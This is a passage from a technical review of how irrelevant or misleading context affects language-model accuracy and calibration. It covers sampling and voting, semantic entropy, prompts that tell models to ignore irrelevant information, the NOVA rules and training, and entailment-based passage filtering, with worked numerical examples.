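Voting raised micro accuracy for every prompting method, but it also helped on the base problems, so some of the gain has nothing to do with distractors. The accuracy gap between base problems and problems with a distractor is a fairer measure of the harm distractors do. Voting cut this gap from 16.5 points to 5.6 with least-to-most prompting and from 22.6 to 7.9 with chain of thought. With zero-shot prompting, it only narrowed the gap from 15.0 points to 11.7, so nearly all of the improvement there was not specific to distractors.

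With chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting, the right answer was among the 20 samples for 99.7% of the problems. This sounds as if the model almost always knew the answer, but 20 samples are a generous allowance. An answer that the model gives only a quarter of the time has a 99.7% chance of turning up at least once:

1 − 0.75²⁰ = 0.997

Such an answer would lose the vote to any single mistake that the model makes the other three-quarters of the time.

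With least-to-most prompting, the vote was wrong on 264 of the 4,000 versions (6.6%). The right answer was missing from the samples on only about 12 of these. On the other 250 or so, the model produced the right answer at least once, but a wrong answer outvoted it. The same thing happened on about 460 versions with chain of thought.

These failures clustered on certain sentences and problems. Macro accuracy reached 45% at best. On each of the other 55 problems, at least one added sentence led the vote to a wrong answer, and on average about 5 of the 40 sentences did. If the failures had been spread at random, a micro accuracy of 93.4% would have given a macro accuracy of about 7%.

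Shi and colleagues did not publish how many samples shared the winning answer when the vote was wrong. Agreement among only 8 of 20 samples would have warned a user, but agreement among 18 would not have.

### Scattered and systematic errors

Distractor errors are scattered when the distractor leads different samples to different wrong answers, and systematic when it leads most samples to the same one. The table uses invented probabilities to show how much this difference matters in a vote over 21 samples, where the most common answer wins.

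| Chance of the right answer | Chance of wrong answers | Vote is right | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | one at 30% | 97% | 0.61 |
| 40% | six at 10% each | about 90% | 1.75 |
| 40% | one at 60% | 17% | 0.67 |
| 10% | one at 90% | almost never | 0.33 |

A single sample is equally likely to be right in the second and third rows. In the second, the errors are scattered, so the vote usually recovers the right answer, and the high entropy is a warning to the user. In the third, the errors are systematic, so the vote is right less often than a single sample, yet the entropy is close to that of the first row, where the vote is nearly always right. No entropy threshold can accept the first row and reject both the third and the last, because the last has the lowest entropy of all.

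Two problems from GSM-IC suggest when wrong answers will agree and when they will differ. All three prompting methods gave the same wrong balance for Lucy, $66, but three different wrong amounts for Maria's spending on soap. These are single answers from different prompts, not repeated samples from one prompt. The difference makes sense, because there is one obvious way to misuse a rent in a question about a balance, but no obvious way to use the number of months in Maria's problem.

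Sampling should then catch errors best when the text confuses a model without suggesting an answer, as off-topic passages do. *Lost in the Noise* found that token entropy rose as near-topic distractors accumulated, which suggests that some distractors do raise a model's measurable uncertainty. Misleading passages should be the hardest case, because they supply the same wrong answer to every sample. When Hu and Qu's inserted lines flipped an answer, the wrong option had an average probability of 0.92, so sampling from those probabilities would return it about nine times in ten, as in the invented counts for the apples example.

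The sampling temperature also affects agreement. If a model faces a single choice between a wrong token at 60% and the right one at 40%, a temperature of 0.7 changes the probabilities to about 64% and 36%. Sampling at a low temperature therefore increases agreement even though the model has no more information. Kuhn and colleagues found that the temperature had a significant effect on how well semantic entropy and the measures they compared it with predicted errors.

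A researcher can tell the two kinds of error apart by drawing 20 samples with the distractor for each question whose answer flipped and recording the share of samples that give the most common wrong answer. None of the GSM-IC results include this share.

### Consistent errors in closed-book answers

Models also repeat the same wrong answer when the input has no distractor. Most evidence on consistent errors comes from questions without distractors, so it shows how often agreement is misleading in general, but not how much more often this happens when a distractor is present.

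Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, looked at questions for which every sampled answer had the same meaning. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The third column below is calculated from the published share of right answers among these questions.

| Model | Test | Unanimous answers that were wrong | AUROC of Semantic Energy on these questions |
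|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese SimpleQA | 44% | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 25% | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | Chinese SimpleQA | 23% | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 14% | 0.658 |

Ma and colleagues write that nearly half of the unanimous answers are wrong in some datasets. That is true only of the first row, but even a 14% error rate is high for answers with an uncertainty of zero.

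Ma and colleagues' remedy, Semantic Energy, uses the raw scores that a model computes for each token before turning them into probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between scores, so two candidate tokens with scores of 12 and 8 get the same probabilities, 98% and 2%, as two with scores of 2 and −2. Ma and colleagues argue that the lost information matters, because high raw scores suggest that the training data contained plenty of similar text. Semantic Energy groups the samples by meaning, as semantic entropy does, then averages the negative raw scores over the tokens of each answer. It adds up these averages within each group, and a lower total means more confidence.

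Across all questions, including those with divided answers, this raised AUROC by 3 to 6 points, for example from 0.716 to 0.761 for Qwen3-8B on Chinese SimpleQA. On the unanimous questions, AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.67, which is better than chance but still weak. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that training does not determine the scale of the raw scores, so they only resemble a true measure of confidence. The method also needs access to those scores. It can't be assumed to catch a distractor, because the peaches change the raw scores of "16" as well as its probability, and the experiments included no distractors.

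*HACK* by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) is the study closest to a distractor experiment, because it changes the text around a question whose answer the model knows. The researchers first asked three open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each question six times and counted the answer as known if all six attempts were right. Then they asked again with a different introduction, such as a request for accurate answers or a remark from a nervous user. Between 3% and 14% of the known answers turned wrong. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate.

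The introduction may not have caused all of these changes, because the first round of questions came with three worked examples and the second with only one.

Simhi and colleagues then measured how certain the models were in the new wrong answers, using the probability of the first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. Depending on the model, the test and the measure, 9% to 43% of the errors counted as certain. With semantic entropy, the share was 11% to 20% for Mistral 7B and 15% to 31% for the instruction-tuned versions of the models. The cutoff for "certain" was the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed confidence such as Lucy's 0.9.

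Changing the prompt did not reliably remove the confident errors. On Natural Questions, with confidence measured by semantic entropy, the confident errors under two introductions overlapped by 13% to 27%, compared with 4% to 10% for random sets of errors of the same size. Some wrong answers recur with high certainty under several wordings, which limits what a method can gain by rewording the input between samples.

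Common misconceptions produce consistent errors of another kind. If a model has learned that the capital of Australia is Sydney, it will say so in every sample. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly. Semantic entropy had an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.58 for Qwen2-7B, and between 0.55 and 0.60 for all four models compared. Simple classifiers that used the models' internal vectors reached 0.80 to 0.94.

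This result has two limits. First, the gap seems specific to misconceptions, because P(True), Qwen2-7B's own judgment of its answers, did about as well as the internal signal on three more ordinary tests. Second, the classifiers judged ready-made pairs of right and wrong answers. Semantic entropy is calculated for each question, so both answers in a pair get the same value. If Cho and colleagues scored it on those pairs, it could hardly have done better than chance.

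Kim, Gal and colleagues tested whether rewording a question can correct an error in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026). They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B closed-book questions in up to 30 wordings, with several instructions and sampling settings. An error was recoverable if any of these produced the right answer. It was persistent (a "confabulation" in the paper) if none did and the model never expressed doubt. When the instructions did not invite the model to admit ignorance, 62% of errors were recoverable and 36% were persistent.

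On average, seven uncertainty-based detectors missed 34% of the persistent errors and 36% of the recoverable ones. When the instructions invited the model to say it didn't know, persistent errors fell to 4% of the total, but the detectors missed 50% of those that remained. These averages are rough because results varied widely between detectors, with standard deviations of about 25 to 34 points. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that compare samples were the best at correcting recoverable errors, which fits the idea that sampling works only when some of the samples are right.

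An error caused by a distractor doesn't fit neatly into either group. The model has the knowledge, since it can answer correctly once the distractor is removed. But the conditions that Kim and colleagues varied would leave a distractor in place, and if the model adds the peaches under all 30 wordings, the error looks persistent. Someone might then conclude that the model lacks the knowledge and add more documents, when removing a sentence would be enough.

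### Sampling with retrieved passages

*Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata, 2025) is the most direct test of sampling on retrieved context. The study gave three open models five passages per question from a search engine. Each model answered once by always choosing the most probable token, then ten more times at temperature 1 to measure uncertainty. The table shows how well several signals separated right answers from wrong ones, as the range of AUROC over six tests.

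| Signal | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.57–0.73 | 0.58–0.79 | 0.61–0.77 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.54–0.69, except 0.51 on one test | 0.65–0.83 | 0.60–0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.62–0.81 | 0.67–0.88 | 0.68–0.82 |
| Trained passage score | 0.70–0.84 | 0.76–0.86 | 0.70–0.86 |

Semantic entropy was better than chance on every test but rarely good. For Llama, grouping the answers by meaning never helped, and plain entropy did better on four of the six tests. P(True) usually beat semantic entropy, but it takes a lot of compute because its prompt included 20 worked examples and a set of sampled answers.

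The trained passage score comes from a small model that reads the question and one passage at a time and predicts whether the larger model would answer correctly from that passage. The answer's score is the highest prediction among the five passages. Because the score doesn't depend on the samples, it can be low when every passage is useless, even if all ten samples agree.

The gap between semantic entropy and the passage score was largest on RefuNQ, a test with questions about things that don't exist. Semantic entropy reached 0.58 to 0.61, and the passage score reached 0.80 to 0.82. A search for something that doesn't exist can only return passages about something else, and this is when near-topic text does the most harm. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata suggest that the models answer such questions confidently and then fail to detect the mistake.

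The scoring may exaggerate the gap because it counts every refusal as a wrong answer. If a model replies ten times that the passages don't contain the answer, its semantic entropy is near zero and its reply counts as a confident error, although it would mislead nobody. The passage score doesn't have this problem because it was trained on the same marking to predict a "wrong" answer when a passage is useless.

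The test also mixes questions with good and bad search results, so it can't show how entropy changes when a distractor flips an answer. The experiment by Zhou, Medina and Chawla comes closer, and uncertainty stayed low on questions where false passages had flipped the answer. The evidence for near-topic passages is mixed, as the Brier scores for sampling agreement from Zhou, Huang and colleagues showed.

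In 2025, Soudani and colleagues looked for a general reason why uncertainty measures do poorly with retrieved documents. They proposed five axioms for how a measure should respond when documents are added to the input, and found that no existing measure met all of them.

The apples example shows why such conditions are hard to meet. It seems reasonable to require that uncertainty not fall when added text turns a right answer into a wrong one, but semantic entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.33. To meet this requirement, a measure would need evidence that the model answered 12 before the peaches were added. Ten samples drawn with the peaches in the prompt provide little such evidence, because only one of them gives the answer 12. A program given only these samples would reasonably treat that answer as the mistake.

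## Prompts that tell the model to ignore irrelevant context

Changing the input might remove a distractor's influence, whereas drawing more samples from the same input does not. The simplest change is to add a sentence warning the model that some of the text may be irrelevant. This requires no training and can be used with any model.

### What a prompt has to restore

In the invented test of 100 questions, a distractor lowered accuracy from 80% to 60% while mean confidence stayed near 0.84, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.05 to 0.24. If a warning raises accuracy to 70% and mean confidence doesn't change, the gap is 0.14, almost three times what it was without the distractor. If the warning also raises mean confidence to 0.95, the gap is 0.25, and the model is more accurate but slightly worse calibrated than without the warning.

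A prompt restores calibration only if confidence matches accuracy as well as it did before anybody added the distractor. For ECE, the share of the damage that a prompt repairs is

share repaired = (ECE with distractor − ECE with distractor and prompt) ÷ (ECE with distractor − ECE without distractor)

The prompt must also restore AUROC, because a user may need to rank answers by confidence. A complete test includes questions without irrelevant context, since the warning could lead a model to ignore information it needs.

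### The instruction and the worked example

Shi and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt on their GSM-IC math problems. In one, they added an instruction before the worked example: "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." In the other, they added a distractor, Liz's 4 peaches, to the worked example about Elsa's and Anna's apples. The solution adds 5 and 7 without mentioning the peaches. The table gives micro accuracy for code-davinci-002, with macro accuracy in brackets.

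| Prompting method | Original prompt | Instruction | Example with distractor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 72.4% (6%) | 77.8% (15%) | 76.8% (14%) | 78.1% (17%) |
| Least-to-most | 77.5% (18%) | 80.6% (25%) | 80.7% (28%) | 82.8% (28%) |
| Program | 54.4% (5%) | 56.7% (6%) | 62.2% (9%) | 63.2% (12%) |

Both changes helped all three methods. The instruction opened with "Solve grade school math problems", but that sentence alone made no significant difference, so the gain came from telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information. For text-davinci-003, the instruction added 2.9 points with chain-of-thought prompting and 0.4 with least-to-most.

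Neither change fully restored accuracy. Least-to-most prompting solved 94% of the base problems but lost 16.5 points to irrelevant context, and the two changes together recovered 5.3 of those points, or about a third. For chain of thought, they recovered a quarter of the loss. Voting over 20 samples did better, although it takes 20 times as much computation.

Shi and colleagues found that the prompt changes did little harm on ordinary problems. On their larger set of GSM8K problems, accuracy changed by −1.5 to +2.1 points. On football questions from DROP, a reading test whose long passages naturally contain irrelevant details, the instruction raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points.

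A prompt that works better on plain problems can work worse on problems with distractors. Using four worked examples instead of one raised chain-of-thought accuracy on GSM8K from 60.3% to 66.3%. But on GSM-IC problems with more than two steps, when the prompt also included the instruction to ignore irrelevant context, using four examples lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 70.6%, so someone who tuned the prompt only on clean questions would pick the less robust version.

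These experiments measured accuracy but not confidence. If the model's confidence had stayed at 0.94, the two changes would have cut the minimum ECE with least-to-most prompting from 0.165 to 0.112. The drop would have come from more answers being right, not from the model getting better at recognizing wrong ones. Lucy would still accept every answer, and with 17.2% of them wrong, she would pay an average of $5.16 per answer in late fees, compared with $3 to look up the balance.

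### Reasoning first, or rewriting first

Another approach is to have the model do more work before it answers. Least-to-most prompting was the most robust on GSM-IC, perhaps because a model that first writes "How many apples does Anna have?" has already chosen the facts it needs. A general request to reason step by step helps less, and its effect on confidence depends on the model.

Liu and colleagues compared a plain prompt with one asking for step-by-step analysis. In their mixed test, some inputs had contradictory passages and some had no gold passage. The step-by-step prompt lowered average ECE from 0.411 to 0.377 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.366 to 0.335 for Qwen2.5-7B. It raised ECE from 0.407 to 0.436 and from 0.437 to 0.474 for the two DeepSeek models, which write long reasoning even with the plain prompt. AUROC changed by at most 0.014.

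Asking for a confidence value at every step was more harmful. With real search results from BM25, this "multi-step" prompt lowered AUROC for all four models compared with the plain prompt. Llama's fell from 0.607 to 0.500, so its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

*System 2 Attention* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023) splits the work into two calls. In the first, the model rewrites the input to keep only the parts that matter for the question. In the second, it answers from the rewritten text. A good rewrite of the apples problem leaves out the peaches, so the second call cannot add them to the total. An instruction to ignore the peaches leaves their tokens in the input, where they still attract attention.

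Weston and Sukhbaatar reported better accuracy than ordinary prompting on GSM-IC problems and on factual questions that came with a user's opinion. They did not measure calibration, and there is reason to expect problems with it. If the rewrite drops the statement that Anna has 2 more apples than Elsa, the second call gets a shorter problem with nothing in it to suggest a missing fact, and may answer 10 with high confidence. Confidence read from the second call leaves out the chance that the first call made a mistake. A program would have to repeat both calls to account for that chance.

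*Lost in the Noise* tested three later methods in which a model also reworks its own context, by refining the prompt, keeping an external memory or organizing what it has learned into a "playbook". None noticeably improved accuracy when distractors were present. They removed only part of the noise and sometimes threw away information the task needed. The model that cleans the context reads the same distractors as the model that answers, and can make the same mistakes.

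### The three NOVA rules

Liu and colleagues wrote a prompt aimed at confidence, not only accuracy. It rests on three rules for how a model should treat retrieved passages:

- **Conflict independence.** When passages contradict each other, the model should set them aside and answer from its own knowledge, with the confidence it would have had without documents.
- **Noise invariance.** Adding irrelevant passages should change neither the answer nor the confidence.
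- **Parametric fallback.** When no passage helps, the model should answer from its own knowledge.

In the prompt, the model first classifies each of three passages. A "highly relevant" passage states or strongly suggests an answer, right or wrong. A "relevant" passage shares only a topic or keywords with the question, and an "irrelevant" one shares neither. If there are no highly relevant passages, or if they contradict each other, the model answers from its own knowledge. Otherwise it answers from the passages. It must always give a "corresponding confidence score".

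The prompt differs from the rules when the only highly relevant passage is false. Nothing in the input contradicts the passage, and the prompt doesn't include an instruction to compare it with what the model already knows, so the prompt directs the model to believe it. This is the situation in ClashEval, where GPT-4o gave up two-thirds of its correct closed-book answers.

The table gives average ECE over four question sets, with AUROC in brackets. The last column gives results for the same models after training on the rules.

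| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt with the rules | Trained on the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411 (0.605) | 0.314 (0.667) | 0.266 (0.751) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 (0.730) | 0.323 (0.697) | 0.264 (0.768) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 (0.657) | 0.373 (0.615) | 0.311 (0.679) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 (0.654) | 0.388 (0.571) | 0.344 (0.723) |
| Mean | 0.405 (0.662) | 0.350 (0.638) | 0.296 (0.730) |

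The prompt lowered ECE for every model. Part of the drop came from its instruction to think step by step, which accounted for 0.031 of the 0.043 drop for Qwen2.5.

Even with the prompt, the two models that had a baseline were still much worse calibrated than with the gold passage alone. Llama's baseline ECE was 0.093, and the prompt reversed about 30% of the increase in ECE on the mixed test. For the DeepSeek version of Llama, the baseline was 0.108 and the prompt reversed 11% of the increase. The comparison is a little unfair to the prompt, because some inputs in the mixed test had no gold passage and no prompt can supply one.

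The fallback itself is a bigger obstacle because the four models were overconfident without documents, with ECE values between 0.538 and 0.682, worse than on the mixed test. A model that followed the fallback rules exactly would reproduce that overconfidence. The rules can lower ECE only if the model also states a lower confidence when it falls back, and the prompt doesn't include that instruction.

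### Better calibrated but harder to sort

AUROC rose for Llama and fell for the other three models. The margin of error for the difference between two of these averages is roughly ±0.035, so Qwen2.5's drop of 0.033 could be chance. The DeepSeek version of Qwen dropped by 0.083, which is too much to be chance. Given one right answer and one wrong one, this model's confidence was higher for the right one 65% of the time with the plain prompt and 57% with the rules.

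An invented example shows what falling ECE and falling AUROC mean together. A model answers ten questions and gets five right.

| | Plain prompt | Prompt with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the five right answers | four at 0.95, one at 0.85 | three at 0.6, two at 0.5 |
| Confidence in the five wrong answers | one at 0.95, four at 0.85 | two at 0.6, three at 0.5 |
| ECE | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.60 |
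| Wrong answers among the five least confident | 4 | 3 |

Someone with time to check only five answers should check the least confident ones, which catches four of the five errors with the plain prompt but only three with the rules, even though the rules improve calibration. Lucy, who checks every answer below 0.9, pays less with the rules. With the plain prompt she accepts five answers, one of them wrong, and pays $15 for five checks and $30 for one late bill. With the rules she checks all ten for $30, which is $15 less, but the assistant no longer saves her any work.

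Ranking is also harder to repair afterwards. Temperature scaling can lower ECE, but it can't restore an ordering that the prompt has disrupted. A prompt that lowers both ECE and AUROC is therefore a poor choice for anyone with the labeled examples that scaling needs.

The pattern is similar with real search results. With Contriever, the prompt lowered Llama's ECE from 0.472 to 0.318 and Qwen2.5's from 0.517 to 0.336, and AUROC rose slightly for both. For the DeepSeek models, ECE fell by only about 0.02, while AUROC fell by about 0.05.

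### Does the conflict rule throw away good evidence?

The conflict rule seems odd for a system meant to look things up. Most pages about Lincoln give his birth year correctly, and one page with the wrong year should not cancel out the others.

By Bayes' rule, the conflict rule is exactly right when two equally reliable, independent sources give different years and no third year is possible. With three sources the result can change. Suppose a reader wrongly remembers 1811 with confidence 0.7, two sources give 1809 and one gives 1811, and each is right 80% of the time. The odds for 1809 are

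(0.3 ÷ 0.7) × 4 × 4 × 0.25 = 1.71

which is a probability of 0.63. The reader should switch to 1809, but the rule keeps 1811 at 0.7.

The rule also loses information when every source disagrees. The home planet question from *The Simpsons* came with three passages naming three different planets. Suppose a reader knows nothing about the subject, there are many possible planets, and each source is right 80% of the time. The chance that a particular source is right and the other two are wrong is proportional to 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032, and the chance that all three are wrong is proportional to 0.2³ = 0.008. The chance that one of the three planets is right is then (3 × 0.032) ÷ (3 × 0.032 + 0.008), or 92%, which gives each planet a 31% chance.

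The trained Llama model applied the rule to this question and answered "Xenon Prime", which none of the passages mentions, at 10% confidence. The plain model had chosen one of the false planets at 80%. Both answers were wrong, but the trained model's low confidence was far more appropriate, and Lucy would have checked its answer. However, the trained model also gave up a one-in-three chance of being right by not choosing one of the three candidates. Listing all three would have been more useful.

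Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a contradictory passage may be right and that the model's own knowledge may be out of date. They argue that the model often can't tell which source is right, so they defend the rule as a cautious way to calibrate, not as the best way to find the true answer. They also say the fallback does not hurt accuracy, but the evidence does not fully support this. After training, average accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points for three models and fell by about 5 for Llama, and these averages cover all inputs, not only those with conflicts.

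The defense does better on calibration. Liu and colleagues replaced the plain model's answers with the trained model's only for inputs with two or more highly relevant passages. Llama's ECE fell from 0.411 to 0.336, and its AUROC rose from 0.605 to 0.659. Qwen2.5's ECE fell from 0.366 to 0.325, and its AUROC barely changed.

Whether the rule suits a real system depends on why its passages disagree. If an old page and a new page name different chief executives, the model's own knowledge is probably as out of date as the old page, so following the rule would probably give an outdated answer. The rule also lets anyone who can get one false page into the search results make the model ignore all the true ones. It makes most sense for well-known facts, where closed-book answers are usually right. A compromise would be for the model to use its own knowledge to choose among the answers in the passages.

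### Training on the same rules

Liu and colleagues also trained the four models to follow the rules, a method they call NOVA. Each model answered questions from HotpotQA 16 times with the rules in the prompt. A program discarded answers that misjudged a passage or didn't apply the rules, then kept the remaining answer with the lowest Brier score for each question. Further filtering left 1,945 examples from the 96,000 answers each model had generated.

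The trained models use the same prompt, so the difference between the last two columns of the earlier table comes from training. Mean ECE fell from 0.405 with the plain prompt to 0.350 with the rules and 0.296 after training. The prompt alone accounted for about half of the reduction, but it lowered mean AUROC, while training raised AUROC for every model. Training only on the answers and confidence values, without the reasoning, did not reduce mean ECE (0.406).

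Liu and colleagues describe the drop in ECE from 0.405 to 0.296 as an improvement of 10.9%. This is the difference in percentage points, and the relative reduction is 27%. For Contriever, they report the same improvement once as 19.1%, in percentage points, and once as 39.0%, in relative terms.

Training didn't restore calibration either. The best two models reached Brier scores of about 0.265, worse than the 0.25 that Liu and colleagues cite as unsatisfactory. The filter may be one cause. Suppose a model answers a hard question 16 times, getting it right once at 90% confidence and wrong 15 times at 20%. The right answer has a Brier score of 0.01 and the wrong ones 0.04, so the filter keeps the right answer at 90% confidence, although a calibrated confidence would be about 6%.

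### Prompting and training on NoisyBench

*Lost in the Noise* used its own benchmark to compare prompting with three kinds of training. The prompt was Corpus-in-Context, a format designed to help models find and use material in a large collection of documents. All three kinds of training used a new dataset of questions with distractors. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to copy good answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers, and a variant called RARE also rewarded quoting or paraphrasing the useful part of the input. The table gives the harmonic mean of 11 test scores.

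| Model and distractor | No change | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | With RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, random documents | 35.7 | 34.8 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, random chat | 34.8 | 32.6 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, near-topic | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, random documents | 11.6 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, random chat | 23.0 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
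| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, near-topic | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, random documents | 45.5 | 45.6 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, random chat | 49.4 | 48.6 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, near-topic | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The prompt changed Qwen3-4B's score by between −6.2% and +2.0%, and Qwen3-30B's by less than 2% either way. For the DeepSeek model, the change ranged from a 27.4% loss with random chat to a 128% gain with near-topic text.

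The 128% gain in this model's harmonic mean is nearly all due to a test of retail customer service, a tool-use test whose low score had pulled the mean down and which rose from 0.8 to 3.5. If the other ten scores had stayed the same, the harmonic mean would still have risen from 6.3 to 14.1. The ordinary mean rose by 24%, from 26.8 to 33.2, mostly because of two tests about the model's self-awareness and survival. The score on the other tool-use test fell from 22.0 to 10.0.

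RARE did best in every row, but the 55.5 in the first row is a mistake. The 11 scores printed for it have a harmonic mean of 44.7, so the gain is 25%, not the 55.4% in the paper. RARE's gains for Qwen3-30B, the strongest of the three models, were between 2% and 7%. The comparison measured only task scores, so it can't show whether any model's confidence became more trustworthy.

### Listing wrong answers in the prompt

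In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) reports a very large improvement in calibration when the prompt includes "distractors". Chhikara asked six models the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, both alone and with four possible answers in random order. One answer was right, and the other three were plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o-mini. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts.

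| Model | Accuracy: question alone | Accuracy: with options | ECE: question alone | ECE: with options | Right answers that turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 | 9% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20.4% | 65.4% | 0.612 | 0.165 | 9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 47.4% | 0.750 | 0.320 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 44.6% | 0.799 | 0.367 | 28% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 44.0% | 0.810 | 0.361 | 30% |
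| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5% | 45.6% | 0.799 | 0.367 | 29% |

GPT-4o's ECE fell by 92%, and the other models' fell by 54% to 73%. The added text contained the correct answer, so these drops are not evidence that distractors improve calibration. The setup was like giving the model a gold passage along with three misleading ones.

Choosing an answer is also easier than recalling one. Random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right but almost no open-ended ones. If GPT-4o knew 35.1% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would score about 51%. It scored 73%, so it must often have recognized an answer it could not produce, or ruled out some of the wrong ones.

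Calibration improved almost entirely because the options made the task easier. Accuracy rose by 38 to 45 points, and ECE fell by 0.41 to 0.45. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, their mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which gives 0.80 to 0.86 for the questions alone and 0.77 to 0.82 with options. On that assumption, the models stated nearly the same confidence in both cases, and the options raised accuracy closer to it.

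GPT-4o lost only 9% of the answers it originally got right, while the small open models lost nearly 30%. Chhikara nevertheless concludes that larger models are more prone to distraction, because harmful changes made up 8.0% of all changes for GPT-4o and about 5% for the small models.

The method has little use outside a test, because someone has to include the right answer in the list. A program could collect candidate answers from search results, but if the search fails, every option would be wrong. A model that keeps stating 80% confidence whatever the list contains would then be about as overconfident as it was on the open questions.

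## Filtering passages and comparing answers with and without them

A prompt leaves the distractor in the input. A filter removes it, usually in four steps:

1. Retrieve one or more passages for the question.
2. Score each passage for whether it supports an answer.
3. Drop the passages that score below a threshold.
4. Answer from the passages that remain. If none remain, return the closed-book answer or decline to answer.

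The score can come from a reranker, a model that reads the question and a passage together and rates how well they match. It can also come from an entailment model, like the one that groups answers for semantic entropy, or from the language model that will answer the question.

### An entailment filter with a fallback

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) tested a simple version of this approach with Llama 2 13B. Without a passage, the model correctly named Steve Burton as the actor who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. It answered incorrectly when given a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing Cooper Barrett.

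The filter scores the passage and the answer together. The model answers twice, once with the passage and once without. An entailment model with 407 million parameters then estimates the probability that the passage entails the question paired with the answer. If the probability is at least 0.5, the program returns the answer based on the passage. Otherwise, it returns the answer produced without it. For questions that need several steps, the model writes intermediate questions, searches for each one and answers it, and every intermediate answer must also pass the check.

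The table gives scores out of 100 on five tests, with one passage per search. The passage was Google's top result, its lowest-ranked result (ninth on average) or a random passage retrieved for another question.

| Test | Closed-book | Top result | Top, filtered | Low-ranked | Low-ranked, filtered | Random | Random, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 41.0 | 38.4 | 30.2 | 29.8 | 28.2 | 29.6 |
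| 2WikiMQA | 32.0 | 56.0 | 39.9 | 33.0 | 32.2 | 27.0 | 32.0 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 60.4 | 65.6 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 68.0 | 55.9 | 41.4 | 47.4 | 39.5 | 47.4 |
| Fermi | 27.7 | 27.4 | 28.2 | 24.0 | 27.7 | 22.1 | 27.7 |

With random passages, the filtered score equaled the closed-book score on all five tests, so the filter removed all the damage. But it also removed much of the benefit of good passages. On 2WikiMQA, whose questions combine several facts, the top search result raised the score by 24 points, and filtering lost 16 of them. On StrategyQA, the filter did no harm mainly because it rejected almost every passage. In a closer analysis with a slightly different prompt, 96% of the top results there had an entailment probability below one third.

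Filtering hurts questions with several steps the most because the filter has to accept a good passage at every step. If the entailment model accepts a good passage 70% of the time, it accepts all the passages needed for a three-step question only 34% of the time.

Yoran and colleagues examined 25 questions from each test on which the passage had led to a right answer despite a low entailment score. In about half, the entailment model was wrong, because the passage did support the answer. In at least a third of the rest, the answer was right although the passage didn't state it, probably because the language model had combined the passage with its own knowledge. The rule would discard those answers even with a better entailment model, because it requires the passage to support the answer by itself.

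Training avoided this loss. Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on at most 1,000 questions per test, each paired with a top-ranked, low-ranked or random passage. On 2WikiMQA, the trained model scored 66.9 with the top result and 41.6 with a random passage. A version trained and tested without passages scored 42.2, so the top result added 24.7 points and a random passage took away only 0.6. The training also taught the model the task, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the filter's.

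These results measure only accuracy, so they do not show whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy after filtering. There is reason to doubt that it did, because a fallback returns a closed-book answer, and the four models that Liu and colleagues tested were most overconfident without documents.

### A strict threshold and a loose one

A hypothetical search system illustrates the trade-off. It retrieves one passage for each of 1,000 questions, and 500 of the passages are gold, 400 near-topic and 100 off-topic. The model answers correctly 90% of the time with a gold passage, 10% with a near-topic one, 30% with an off-topic one and 40% with no passage.

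| Filter | Gold kept | Near-topic kept | Off-topic kept | Answers from a passage that are right | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 400 | 100 | 52% | 520 |
| Loose | 450 | 200 | 0 | 65% | 565 |
| Strict | 300 | 50 | 0 | 79% | 535 |

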